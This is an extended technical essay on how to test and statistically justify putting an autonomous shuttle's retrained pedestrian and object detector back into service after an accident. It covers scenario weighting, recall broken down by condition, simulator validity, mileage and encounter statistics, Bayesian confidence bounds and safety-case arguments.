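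Risk weighting concentrates tests on scenarios that are likely or would cause serious harm. Douchain and Arbaretier describe a method from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that starts with likelihood. Engineers estimate the probability of each condition and multiply the estimates to get the probability of a scenario. They discard contradictory scenarios, such as rain on a dry road, and may ignore extremely improbable ones. One example combines conditions including snow, a frozen road, an animal less than ten metres away and a failure of the main system. Multiplying the document's figures gives a probability of 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the printed result is ten times smaller.

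Multiplying probabilities in this way assumes the conditions are independent. In the example, roads are frozen 5% of the time and it snows 20% of the time, so the method gives 1% for both together. If roads freeze only when it snows, the correct figure is 5%.

A second problem is that scenarios that are individually rare can be common when taken together. If all 19,200 combinations were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 0.005%, and a developer could neglect every one. Limiting the total probability of all the scenarios left out is safer.

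The document also recommends putting the most effort into the most probable scenario, which in its example is another vehicle on a dry road in clear weather with no faults. That seems a poor use of effort after an accident, because the shuttle has probably handled this scenario thousands of times. A child stepping into the road at dusk is rarer but deserves more tests, because the harm would be greater and the detector is more likely to fail.

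A reasonable plan would use a random sample to estimate average performance, pairwise tests to cover a broad range of combined conditions, and many extra tests of the most dangerous combinations and of conditions close to those of the accident. The results should stay separate, because the extra tests of difficult scenes would distort the average.

### What results by condition reveal

SMIRK easily met its overall requirement for detecting nearby pedestrians, but it did much worse when they were at the edge of the image. Within 50 metres, the network missed the pedestrian in 165 of 92,592 verification images, or 0.18%, when the requirement allowed 7%. In the 1,031 images where the pedestrian touched the edge of the picture, it also missed 165, or 16%. The matching counts suggest that almost all the close misses were people entering or leaving the camera's view. At a crossing, such a person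 could be about to step into the shuttle's path.

The ODD in Borg and colleagues' simulation contains no parked cars, so none of the pedestrians they call occluded was standing behind one. The 16% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how the network would perform with a half-hidden child.

The anomaly detector caused another problem that does not show up in the average. It rejected all the simple shapes, but it also rejected real pedestrians, and misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927, or 3.2% of the images, which is still well below the limit. However, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were images of men, and the only man in the verification data was the construction worker. The anomaly detector had apparently treated a person in work clothes as something other than a pedestrian, which matters to an operator whose route passes roadworks.

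Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method for keeping such results apart while a system is in use. They divide the ODD into situations, such as "fog, dawn or dusk", and count detections and misses in each. In their main experiment, they then calculate

expected recall = (detected + 1) / (total + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (total + 2)

The added numbers represent the lack of knowledge before any data arrive, when the expected recall is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. The uncertainty falls towards zero as evidence accumulates. If the system estimates an 80% probability that it is in fog, it assigns 80% of a miss to fog and the rest to the other possible situations.

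In a simulated check with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the correct values over 5,000 cycles. The researchers then tested a YOLOv12 detector on a public collection of driving images. These are its results for people:

| Situation | Detected | Total | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All together | 16,101 | 24,650 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
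| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 4,242 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 375 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 22 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure barely reflects the sharp drop in recall in fog because those 22 people make up less than 0.1% of the total. The sample is small, and several of the people may have been in the same image, so the true recall could be quite different from 25%. The result is still a good reason to collect more data or suspend the service in such fog.

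Herd and colleagues also combine the results from all the situations into one figure, weighting each situation by how often it occurs. For people, this figure was again 65.3%, but its uncertainty was about 21 times that of the simple total because the weighted calculation carries over the uncertainty about rare situations.

In CUBICS, the number of situations still multiplies, just as the test combinations do. The method counts a missed person at three metres the same as one at 60 metres, and it can't account for situations that nobody defined. Wrong labels can also inflate its estimates. When the researchers deliberately assigned clear-day results to fog, the expected recall in fog rose. The method also keeps all old evidence, so a developer who retrains the detector should restart the counts or rerun the old recordings through the new model. Otherwise, the old model's detections count towards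 the new model's results.

Engineers can also use the data to identify difficult conditions. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, grouped images from the same collection by weather, road type, time of day and properties such as brightness and contrast. They rated a YOLOv5 detector as reliable in eight of the ten groups and excluded the other two from the ODD. One was clear nights on city streets with poor visibility. The other was overcast days on city streets with a certain brightness and contrast, which few people would have listed as difficult.

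Even in the conditions that Salvi and colleagues kept as reliable, they estimated a miss rate of about 23% per image, including an allowance for sampling error. A restriction based on image contrast also works only if the shuttle measures contrast continuously and stops when the contrast leaves the permitted range.

### How far to generalise from the accident

After the accident in Eiheiji, the developers could have treated the missed object as one particular bicycle, as an example of parked bicycles, or as an example of thin objects at the edge of the path. This choice determines what belongs in the test set.

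If the problem is defined as this bicycle alone, the test set needs only the accident recording and some re-enactments in different light. A model can pass that test by memorising the bicycle, so that definition is too narrow unless the investigation found something very unusual about that bicycle. Defining the problem as parked bicycles requires a test set with many of them, from different angles and against different backgrounds, including some with baskets or child seats and some lying on the ground.

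If the problem is thin objects, the test set also needs walking frames, pushchair handles, crutches and low branches. The camera network may have no class for some of these, so the developer has to test the whole perception system, not just the network. A bicycle pedal and the wheel of a walking frame can stick into the path in the same way, and the shuttle should stop for both, however it classifies them.

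Testing the old model can help decide how broadly to define the weakness. If it detected 95% of other thin objects but only 60% of parked bicycles, the weakness is probably specific to bicycles. If it also missed walking frames, the broader group describes the weakness better. The developer should choose the group before looking at the retrained model's results, or they will be tempted to pick the one on which that model does well.

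When in doubt, it makes sense to test the broader group and report results for the narrower ones separately. Otherwise a good overall score could hide a continuing weakness with parked bicycles, as the overall figure from Eiheiji could have.

### When a simulated detection counts as evidence

Simulation can test combinations of conditions that rarely occur on a real route, such as a child stepping out in fog at dusk. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of how simulated tests differ from reality. It distinguishes false confidence, where the simulator misses a real failure, from false alarms, where a failure occurs only in the simulator. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence is more dangerous because it could put an unsafe shuttle back on the road.

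Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that a simulator suitable for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. Planning depends on where a pedestrian is, but a camera network's output also depends on details such as the texture of a coat, glare on the road and sensor noise.

As in an accident investigation, engineers first have to run the same model on real encounters and on their simulated copies. Suppose the model misses the pedestrian in ten of 100 real encounters. In the simulator, it misses three of those ten pedestrians and detects everyone else. The results agree in 93% of encounters, but the simulator did not reproduce seven of the ten misses. Agreement on misses therefore matters more than overall agreement. Engineers should also compare the distance at which the model first detects each pedestrian,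 and check each condition for which they intend to use the simulator, because matching results in sunshine do not validate simulated fog.

They have to repeat the comparison after retraining, since the new model may react to different details. This is especially important if the added training data came from the same simulator. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) reports that detectors trained only on images from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, performed poorly on real data. The experiment used event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of complete pictures, so the size of the gap may differ for ordinary cameras.

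Matching results on real and simulated images can still be misleading if the model reached them for different reasons. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The researchers take a real image and its simulated counterpart, and search for a small change to each that shifts the model's output by a set amount. The pixels that had to change show which parts of each image mattered to the result, and the researchers compare the two maps of these pixels.

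Safaei and colleagues used ten image generators and three driving models to test whether a model uses the same parts of real and simulated images. Neither similar appearance nor similar output reliably showed that it did. For example, a model might recognise a simulated pedestrian from an artificial outline that real pedestrians don't have, and matching output would then be weak evidence of how the model performs in other scenes. The three models predicted steering angles, drivable areas and lane lines, so pedestrian detectors still need their own test. The researchers present the method as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate.

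Simulators are especially weak at showing how often a detector raises false alarms. SMIRK's simulated world contained only scripted objects, so the network was never shown an oddly shaped bush or a coat on a fence. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this severely limited the variety of objects the network had to reject. All the simulated pedestrians also had the same radar signature. Ordinary recordings from the shuttle's own route are better evidence of how often false alarms occur, and they cost very little.

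Test tracks avoid many of these problems because the sensors, brakes and light are real. Engineers can also repeat a scenario with the same settings. Douchain and Arbaretier list the disadvantages as cost, preparation time, limited variety and the use of dummies in place of pedestrians. A track is therefore very suitable for tests with parked bicycles, since real ones can be used safely, but less so for tests with a running child. Running the same scenario on the track and in the simulator provides another check on the simulator.

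Mixed-reality tests combine a real, moving vehicle with virtual road users added by software. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi and Flores Valdez, 2025) compared this approach with software simulation, a real vehicle connected to a simulated environment, and fully real tests. Mixed reality made perception more realistic without giving up safety or control. The developer still needs to validate detections of virtual road users, such as a child added to a real camera image, because they are simulated.

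### What a short fixed route makes easier

Shuttle developers know exactly where the vehicle will drive, so they can record the whole route in every type of weather and light they list, which a robotaxi company can't do for a city. Suppose they divide a two-kilometre route into 100 sections of 20 metres. With six types of weather and four light levels, that makes 2,400 combinations of place and conditions. Each trip passes through all 100 sections, so 24 well-timed trips could cover all 2,400.

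These recordings would be enough to check whether a signpost, fence or shadow causes false braking. They would also show where a hedge or a bend hides pedestrians until the shuttle is close. So a short route does largely make coverage of the permanent surroundings manageable.

A fixed route limits the locations to be tested much more than it limits what the shuttle may encounter there. Adding eight object types brings the total number of test combinations back to 19,200, and the developer can't arrange for every kind of road user to appear in every section. The bicycle at Eiheiji, for example, was not a fixed part of the route.

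Parked vehicles can also change scenes that the developer has already tested. A shuttle that normally detects someone approaching a crossing from 20 metres away may detect them from only five metres when a delivery van is parked at the kerb. At 20 km/h, the shuttle needs about 10.5 metres to stop with ordinary braking. Even hundreds of tests of the empty crossing do not cover this case.

Complete coverage takes a long time because conditions change with the seasons. Leaves fall, the sun gets lower, and people wear dark coats and open umbrellas. A year-round service needs at least a year of recordings to include each season once, and recordings from a mild winter may not prepare it for a harsh one. The Eiheiji service avoids part of this problem by stopping for the winter. Other developers can test a retrained model on recordings from earlier seasons if they kept the raw data and haven't changed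 or moved the sensors.

Roadworks bring cones, barriers and workers, and may shift the shuttle's path so that its cameras see familiar places from new angles. The simplest response is to exclude roadworks from the ODD and suspend the service until someone checks the new layout. This works only if the operator learns about the roadworks before the first trip of the day.

Traffic can change more gradually, for example when a new school brings more children to a crossing or electric scooters become popular. There seem to be no published figures on how often such changes occur along shuttle routes, so a developer can't assume that last year's test set is still adequate. Staff can compare a sample of each month's encounters with the test set. If they find 30 cargo bikes in the sample and none in the test set, the list of object types is out of date, even though the route hasn't changed.

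## How much test evidence a retrained model needs

A retrained shuttle that drives 50,000 km without hitting anyone may be safer than before, or it may have been lucky. How much luck could explain depends on how rare the events are. Let λ be the average number of events per km. If events are independent and λ stays constant, the probability of driving n km without one is

P(no event) = e^(−λn)

Suppose the authority wants 95% confidence that λ is below one event per 100,000 km. The shuttle must then drive far enough without an event that a vehicle exactly at this limit would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3.00, so the distance n is about 300,000 km.

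If one event occurs, the shuttle has to drive further. The probability of at most one event is e^(−λn)(1 + λn), which falls to 5% when λn = 4.74, or after about 474,000 km. The same multipliers apply to encounters, in which the shuttle either detects a road user in time or misses them:

| Events or misses | Distance to show fewer than 1 event per 100,000 km | Encounters to show fewer than 1 miss in 1,000 |
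| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300,000 km | 3,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 km | 4,740 |
| 2 | 630,000 km | 6,300 |

The developer should choose a row before the test starts. Moving down a row after each event gives an unsafe shuttle several chances to pass by luck.

The Jacksonville service drove about 98,000 km in autonomous mode in its first year, so it would need about three event-free years to reach 300,000 km. At Eiheiji, three carts driving nonstop at 12 km/h for eight hours would cover 288 km a day. Operating about 90 days a year, they would need more than 11 event-free years to reach the same total. If the developer retrained the model again before then, the kilometres already driven might not count as evidence for the new version.

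Kalra and Paddock made this argument for road vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, and automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. The Jacksonville shuttles would need about 4,500 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, so a developer also needs to measure something that happens more often.

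### Encounters and frames

Encounters with pedestrians are far more common than accidents. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 encounters without a miss is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Such a run therefore supports a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, but only under the same conditions. A shuttle that meets 100 pedestrians a year in fog at dusk would take 30 years to reach 3,000 encounters. After one year without a miss, the developer could claim only that the miss rate in those conditions is below about 3%.

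It is tempting to count camera frames instead, because one encounter produces dozens of them. A cart approaching a bicycle at Eiheiji took about 64 images, so 3,000 images represent only 47 approaches. The images in one approach show the same bicycle against the same fence in the same light, and if the network misses the bicycle in one image, it will probably miss it in the next. Statisticians estimate how much such a sample is really worth with

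effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of images, m the number per encounter, and ρ the correlation between results within an encounter. With ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 images are worth about 92 independent ones. With ρ = 1, they are worth 47, one for each approach. Even if the network misses nothing, 47 approaches support a miss rate below only about 6%, whereas a developer who treated the images as independent would claim 0.1%.

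A model with 99% recall per frame can miss different pedestrians in scattered frames, or it can miss one pedestrian in all 60 frames of an encounter. If misses were independent, the probability of missing a given pedestrian in all 60 frames would be practically zero (0.01⁶⁰). Assuming independence therefore means treating the most dangerous failure as practically impossible before any testing is done.

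In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each decision by a safety monitor as one test, not each camera or lidar sample. They add that even successive decisions may depend on each other. For a claim about detecting pedestrians in time, it is safer to count each whole encounter as one test.

Encounters may not be independent either. If 3,000 encounters involve the same 200 commuters, they provide much less information about other people. Herd and colleagues warn that misses may cluster in conditions that nobody recorded separately, such as dark clothing at night.

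According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor who isn't sure that tests are independent at first gains confidence from a run without failures, but eventually loses it as the run gets longer. This is because a very long run without failures could also come from a long stretch of easy conditions. Adding more encounters from the same week doesn't make this explanation less plausible, but spreading encounters over different days, people and places does.

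### Whether the old model's mileage counts

Suppose the old model drove 200,000 km with one event, and the retrained model has driven 50,000 km with none. There are at least three ways to calculate a 95% upper bound on the new event rate:

| Treatment | Evidence | Upper bound per 100,000 km | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pool everything | 1 event in 250,000 km | 1.9 | Retraining did not change the event rate |
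| Start afresh | 0 events in 50,000 km | 6.0 | The old mileage says nothing about the new model |
| Pool the distance but drop the event | 0 events in 250,000 km | 1.2 | Retraining removed the cause of the event and did no harm |

The argument for pooling the old and new models' test evidence is that most of the shuttle hasn't changed. It has the same brakes, route and planning software, and the new detector probably recognises most of the same people. If retraining reduced the event rate, pooling would be cautious, because it would count the old model's event in the new model's estimated rate.

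But the developer retrained the model because of that event, to lower the event rate. Pooling data from the old and new models assumes that the rate stayed the same, which contradicts any claim that the repair worked. If regression errors made the new model worse, the pooled figure could also hide the increase. The old model had 0.5 events per 100,000 km. A new model with four times that rate would still have a 37% chance of driving 50,000 km without an event.

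Dropping the event gives the most favourable number but is the least justified option. It assumes that the repair works, which the test should show, and still counts all the old kilometres that happened to go well.

Collecting test evidence afresh after retraining is the easiest approach to defend, and it matches established practice. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests that support a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. Salako and Muhammad apply their results only between significant updates, which include further training and changes to the decision threshold.

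Under the rule in IEC 61508, every repair sets the test evidence back to zero, which gives developers a reason to postpone repairs. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think it reasonable to call this rule too strict. They argue that small changes can ruin reliability but rarely do, so the old evidence is still relevant but worth less. It is hard to work out how much weight the old evidence should keep.

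### What conservative Bayesian inference adds

In the calculations so far, 95% confidence means that a shuttle with an event rate at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of doing this well. It does not mean that the shuttle is 95% likely to be safe. To calculate the probability that it is safe, an assessor has to use Bayesian inference, which starts with a belief about the event rate, called a prior, and updates it as evidence arrives.

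A complete prior gives a probability for every possible event rate, and few assessors can justify that much detail. When events are very rare, the unjustified details can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely by researchers at City, University of London, requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. The result is the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

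Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, need two beliefs. The assessor has confidence θ that the vehicle meets an engineering goal g, which is stricter than the limit L that it has to satisfy. The assessor is also certain that the event rate is no lower than some tiny value, since a tyre can always burst. When no event has occurred, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly g and the rest on a rate just above L. A vehicle just above the limit isn't safe enough, but among the unsafe vehicles it is the most likely to complete a long run without an event. After n event-free km, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is

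c = θe^(−gn) / (θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−Ln))

For a shuttle with a limit of one event per 100,000 km and a goal 100 times stricter, reaching 95% takes these distances:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Event-free distance needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 519,000 km |
| 50% | 297,000 km |
| 90% | 75,000 km |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for fatal accidents. An assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 69 million miles and one with 10% needs 476 million, compared with the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock require.

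The reduction in testing comes entirely from the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations, experience with similar projects, and above all verification of simple safety subsystems that don't rely on machine learning. But such assessments can be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

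After an accident, the assessor can't simply reuse the old prior. Suppose they considered only two event rates possible, the goal and the limit, and were 90% confident that the old model met the goal. One event in 200,000 km would reduce this confidence to about 39%. If the retrained model started from 39%, it would need about 341,000 event-free km, more than under the classical calculation. To start from 90% again, the developer needs good evidence that the repair worked, from both the investigation and the tests.

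An event during the new test greatly increases the distance required. In the example with 90% prior confidence, if the lowest conceivable rate is one event per billion km, a single event raises the required distance from 75,000 km to about a million. If a good shuttle would almost never have an event, having one is strong evidence that this shuttle isn't good. If the lowest conceivable rate is instead one event per trillion km, the distance rises to about 1.7 million km, so the assessor should justify that rate as carefully as θ.

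Salako and Muhammad show that the type of failure can also affect how much evidence is needed. In one of their examples, a safety monitor makes an error after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows whether the error was a missed danger or a false alarm may need about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who doesn't know the type, and uses a model that ignores it, needs about a thousandth as many, so a log that omits the type can make the system look better. If the assessor thinks it possible that a good monitor would never make one of the two types of error, a single error of known type removes all confidence, and no amount of correct operation restores it.

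### Credit for driving before the change

To use the old version's mileage, Zhao and colleagues add another belief, a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence. If φ is 100%, the new version needs no further driving. At 99% it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% about 170 million.

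The last figure is oddly higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed from scratch. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met its goal, but the only support for the new version is the weaker claim that it is probably no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing the results with and without the old evidence, but advise against simply discarding it.

Oddly, beyond a certain point, more event-free mileage with the old version can also reduce confidence in the new one. Salako and colleagues explain that a belief like "the new version is 95% likely to be no worse" doesn't specify when the remaining 5% applies. In the worst case, the new version fails to meet the limit precisely when the old one was extremely good, and more event-free driving makes it more likely that the old one was that good.

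Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid this with a stronger assumption, unconditional improvement, which holds that the new version is no worse than the old with probability φ, whatever the old version's failure rate was. Mileage from the old version then always helps, but under the worst prior, confidence in the new version cannot exceed φ before it has driven at all. In the shuttle example, if φ is 90%, the new version would still have to drive 75,000 km even after unlimited event-free mileage with the old one.

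This assumption suits an added independent safety layer well. If the layer can only make the shuttle stop more often, the shuttle should hit people only in situations where it would have hit them before. There may be exceptions, such as when extra stops cause other collisions, but Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues consider it quite rare for an extra safety channel to reduce safety. There is no comparable reason for confidence in a retrained network, because it can miss pedestrians whom the old one detected.

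The developer's record may help set φ, because it shows how often earlier retraining made the model worse. But even if none of 20 earlier rounds did, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful rounds is about 14%. That supports a φ of about 86%, which is too low for 95% confidence without new driving.

A more basic obstacle to using these methods after an accident is that all three publications assume the old version ran without a failure, and the old model in the example had an event. If nobody was hurt, the developer could avoid this problem by making a claim only about injuries. But choosing that definition of failure after the event would exclude the evidence that led to the retraining.

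*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) also gives earlier evidence partial credit, but for a vehicle that stays the same while its surroundings change. In the paper's example, the vehicle moves from winter to summer, and the share of difficult scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. The paper estimates that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. This estimate is only approximate, because the stated assumptions allow a prior under which 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios give about 85% confidence, not the reported figure of roughly 90%. The paper leaves software changes to future work, so the method could help carry a retrained model's evidence from one season to the next, but not the old model's evidence to the new model.

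Another approach is to limit how much the shuttle drives while evidence is still accumulating. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes extending operation in stages, each supported by safe operation so far. This is attractive because the same evidence can justify a short extension but not a long one. For example, if the assessor starts with a flat prior, in which every event probability per km is equally plausible, 50,000 event-free km give a 91% chance that the next 5,000 km will also be event-free, but only a 50% chance for the next 50,000 km.

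### Which risk target to use

All these distances depend on the limit, and one event per 100,000 km was only an example. The American average for human drivers, 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, is a poor basis for setting the limit for a shuttle at 12 km/h because it includes fast roads and drunk drivers. A slow shuttle could easily have a lower death rate and still injure more people per km than a careful bus driver, particularly if its passengers stand.

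Comparing the shuttle with the transport it replaces is more relevant. Railway and other safety engineers have long used versions of this principle under names such as "globally at least equivalent". For a shuttle, the best comparison is often a bus with a driver on the same route, with passengers' falls included. However, the bus's injury rate is uncertain too. Suppose the bus injured four people in a million km. If that were its true rate, the shuttle would have to drive 750,000 km without an injury to show that it is at least as safe. But the bus's true rate could plausibly be as low as 1.4 per million km, in which case the shuttle would need about 2.2 million km without an injury.

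At Eiheiji, the carts run on a path otherwise reserved for pedestrians and cyclists. If the developers had to show that the path is as safe as it was without carts, they would have to meet a much stricter target than the one set by the bus comparison.

Test mileage is a weak way to check the target that the public and the injured person probably care about most, "It must not happen again." If retraining had not changed the event rate of one per 200,000 km, the shuttle would still have a 78% chance of driving 50,000 km without a repeat. It would take about 600,000 event-free km to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all.

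This target is easier to test by counting encounters instead of kilometers. Suppose the shuttle passes a bicycle that sticks into its path every 50 km, or 2,000 times in 100,000 km, and would hit every one that it missed. To keep such collisions below one per 100,000 km, it must miss fewer than 1 in 2,000. Showing this takes about 6,000 encounters without a miss. If an independent safety layer stops the shuttle in 90% of the cases where the network misses the bicycle, the network must miss fewer than 1 in 200, and 600 encounters without a miss are enough. The developer then has to show that the 90% is right for the bicycles the network misses, since these may also be the hardest for the other sensors to detect.

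This calculation covers one type of collision. An authority that sets a limit for all collisions has to divide it between parked bicycles, pedestrians and every other hazard, so each hazard gets a smaller share and needs more encounters. I would therefore use two targets after an accident. The first is a strict target for the type of failure that occurred, which is tested with encounters and can be met before passengers return. The second is a limit on all injuries, based on comparable transport, and for years any judgment that the shuttle meets it will usually depend on prior beliefs.

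### Near misses as substitutes for crashes

Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, an early reply to Kalra and Paddock. On Bishop's reading of Kalra and Paddock's graph, a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year. Seat belts and airbags would still prevent many crashes from becoming fatal in driverless cars, but many shuttle passengers have neither, so the usual ratio of crashes to deaths may not apply to them.

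A shuttle developer may also want to count near misses. Suppose the old model had 20 dangerous encounters in 200,000 km, one of which ended in a collision, and the new model has two in 50,000 km. The 95% upper bound for the new model is 12.6 dangerous encounters per 100,000 km. If one in 20 still leads to a collision, the upper bound on collisions is 0.63 per 100,000 km, about a tenth of the bound of 6 from starting afresh.

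Almost all of this gain comes from the ratio of one in 20, which is based on a single collision, so the true ratio could be as high as about one in five. Retraining can also change the ratio. A more sensitive detector may make the shuttle brake hard for leaves, which adds harmless events to the count. A detector that misses more people may record fewer near misses, so the count can fall even though the shuttle has become more dangerous.

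Counting how often human drivers take over from the system has a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues consider forecasts based on this count useful for planning, but not for safety claims.

Near misses are more useful for rejecting a model than for accepting it. The old model had 10 dangerous encounters per 100,000 km, so an equally good new model would average five in 50,000 km. The chance of it having 12 or more would be only about 0.5%. If the new model did have 12, and the way of finding near misses hadn't changed, the operator would have good reason to stop the service before anyone was hit.

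## Arguing that the changed system is safe

Even if a retrained shuttle detects 6,000 bicycles in a row, it may still slide on wet leaves or throw a passenger to the floor. A safety case combines the evidence on perception and these other hazards in one structured argument. It starts with a broad claim, such as "the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk on this route", and divides it into narrower claims until tests or other evidence can support each one. It also records the assumptions behind each step. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning, evidence and assumptions.

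Here is part of a safety case for an imaginary cart that drives at 12 km/h on a path like the one at Eiheiji:

| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The cart detects pedestrians in time | The network's recall on route images; braking tests with a dummy |
| The cart detects parked bicycles in time | The network's recall on route images |
| The brakes stop the cart within five metres | Measurements of the brakes alone |
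| The cart rarely brakes hard for no reason | A count of false stops in a month of service |
| The path is normally clear | Staff inspect it every morning |

Suppose the cart hits a parked bicycle that its network missed. This refutes the claim about parked bicycles, but the recall figure may have been accurate. The mistake was assuming that an average over all objects also held for parked bicycles. The claim about pedestrians relied on the same assumption, so it is weaker too, even though the cart hasn't hit any. The network might be just as bad at detecting people in wheelchairs. The accident also casts doubt on the claim that the path is clear, because someone left the bicycle there after the morning inspection.

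Retraining affects a different set of evidence:

| Evidence | Weaker after the accident? | Out of date after retraining? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall on route images | Yes | Yes |
| Braking tests with a dummy | No | Yes, where the camera triggers the brakes |
| Measurements of the brakes alone | No | No |
| Count of false stops | No | Yes |
| Morning inspections | Yes | No |

Developers will forget to recount false stops if they look only at the accident, and will forget the inspections if they look only at the software change.

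*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends naming the model version in the top claim and stating in advance which changes require revalidation. It also warns against pooling evidence that shares a weakness. In the example, the recall figure and the dummy tests both depend on the same network, so they don't support the claim about pedestrians independently.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an update may need only local checks if it respects the component's interface contract, which is the agreement about what the component passes to the rest of the system. For a detector, the contract would have to cover what the scores mean, not just their format. A retrained detector still produces boxes, classes and scores, but if its scores are generally lower, the old threshold will discard more pedestrian detections. There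 are no firm rules yet for deciding which claims still hold after an update.

Assurance 2.0, a newer approach, makes hidden assumptions easier to find. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes two of its additions. A side claim justifies a step in the reasoning, and a defeater is a reason why a claim might be false, which the developer must either refute or openly accept as a remaining risk. For the cart, the side claim would be "the average recall holds for each type of object", and an obvious defeater is "the network may miss most parked bicycles". Writing this defeater down before the accident would have revealed that no test ruled it out. Writing defeaters down is even more useful after an accident, when the developer is eager to resume the service and may look mainly for evidence that supports doing so.

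### Six premises about the retrained model

The argument that a retrained model is safe for its ODD usually has six premises:

1. The investigation found the cause correctly.
2. The repair removes that cause.
3. Nothing important got worse.
4. The tests represent the ODD.
5. The remaining risk is acceptable.
6. Monitoring will catch the remaining errors.

If a developer is 95% sure of each of the six premises, and the premises are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. The shuttle may still be safe if one premise is false, but this argument would no longer show it.

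Investigators tend to stop at the first plausible cause, although an accident can have several. At Eiheiji, the camera missed the bicycle, but the public evidence doesn't establish that a correct detection would have stopped the cart. Even if a developer repairs every suspected cause and tests that the whole cart stops for a protruding pedal, they still need a sound diagnosis to justify confidence in situations that nobody tested. Tests alone can't prove the cart safe throughout its operational design domain because they would require too many encounters.

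The retrained network may have learned to recognise the fence behind the bicycles in the new training pictures rather than the bicycles themselves. Engineers can check for this by testing it on bicycles in other places, and by editing the bicycle out of a picture to see whether the network still reports one. These tests are a good way to check the repair for parked bicycles, but they don't reveal other gaps in the training data.

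Developers should define which misses are important before they compare the old and new models, because otherwise a developer who finds 50 new misses could decide that none of them was important. For example, an important miss could be a failure to detect any person or object in the shuttle's path at roughly its stopping distance. The assessor can then classify the misses without knowing which model made them.

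Tests on recorded scenes can catch regressions only in those scenes. To find others, the developer can drive the shuttle without passengers while the old and new models process the same sensor data, and have engineers review every case where their outputs differ. This requires no labels in advance and can be done while the service is suspended. It will not reveal objects that both models miss.

The accident is evidence that the developers did not fully understand the ODD. They can add the missing objects and conditions to the test list, but the people who wrote the old list often write the new one too. It would help to invite cyclists, wheelchair users and the staff who drive or supervise the shuttle to add to it. Limiting the ODD to conditions for which there is good evidence would also help, although the shuttle would then run less often.

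A cyclist on the path at Eiheiji bears some of the remaining risk from the carts and may gain nothing from them. Whether that is acceptable is partly a moral question, which test results can't settle. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists several principles that developers use under ISO 21448, including that the new system must be at least as safe as a comparable existing one and that the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable.

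A cart can satisfy the first principle and fail the second if, for example, it injures fewer people than a bus would, but a cheap extra sensor would have prevented half of the injuries. The developer can choose the principle before testing and report the risk to passengers and to other path users separately, so that the authority and the public can at least judge the choice.

Numerical targets are hard to verify directly. Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example. Showing with 95% confidence that a shuttle meets this target would take about three million event-free kilometres, so a developer would have to infer the event rate from detection rates and braking tests.

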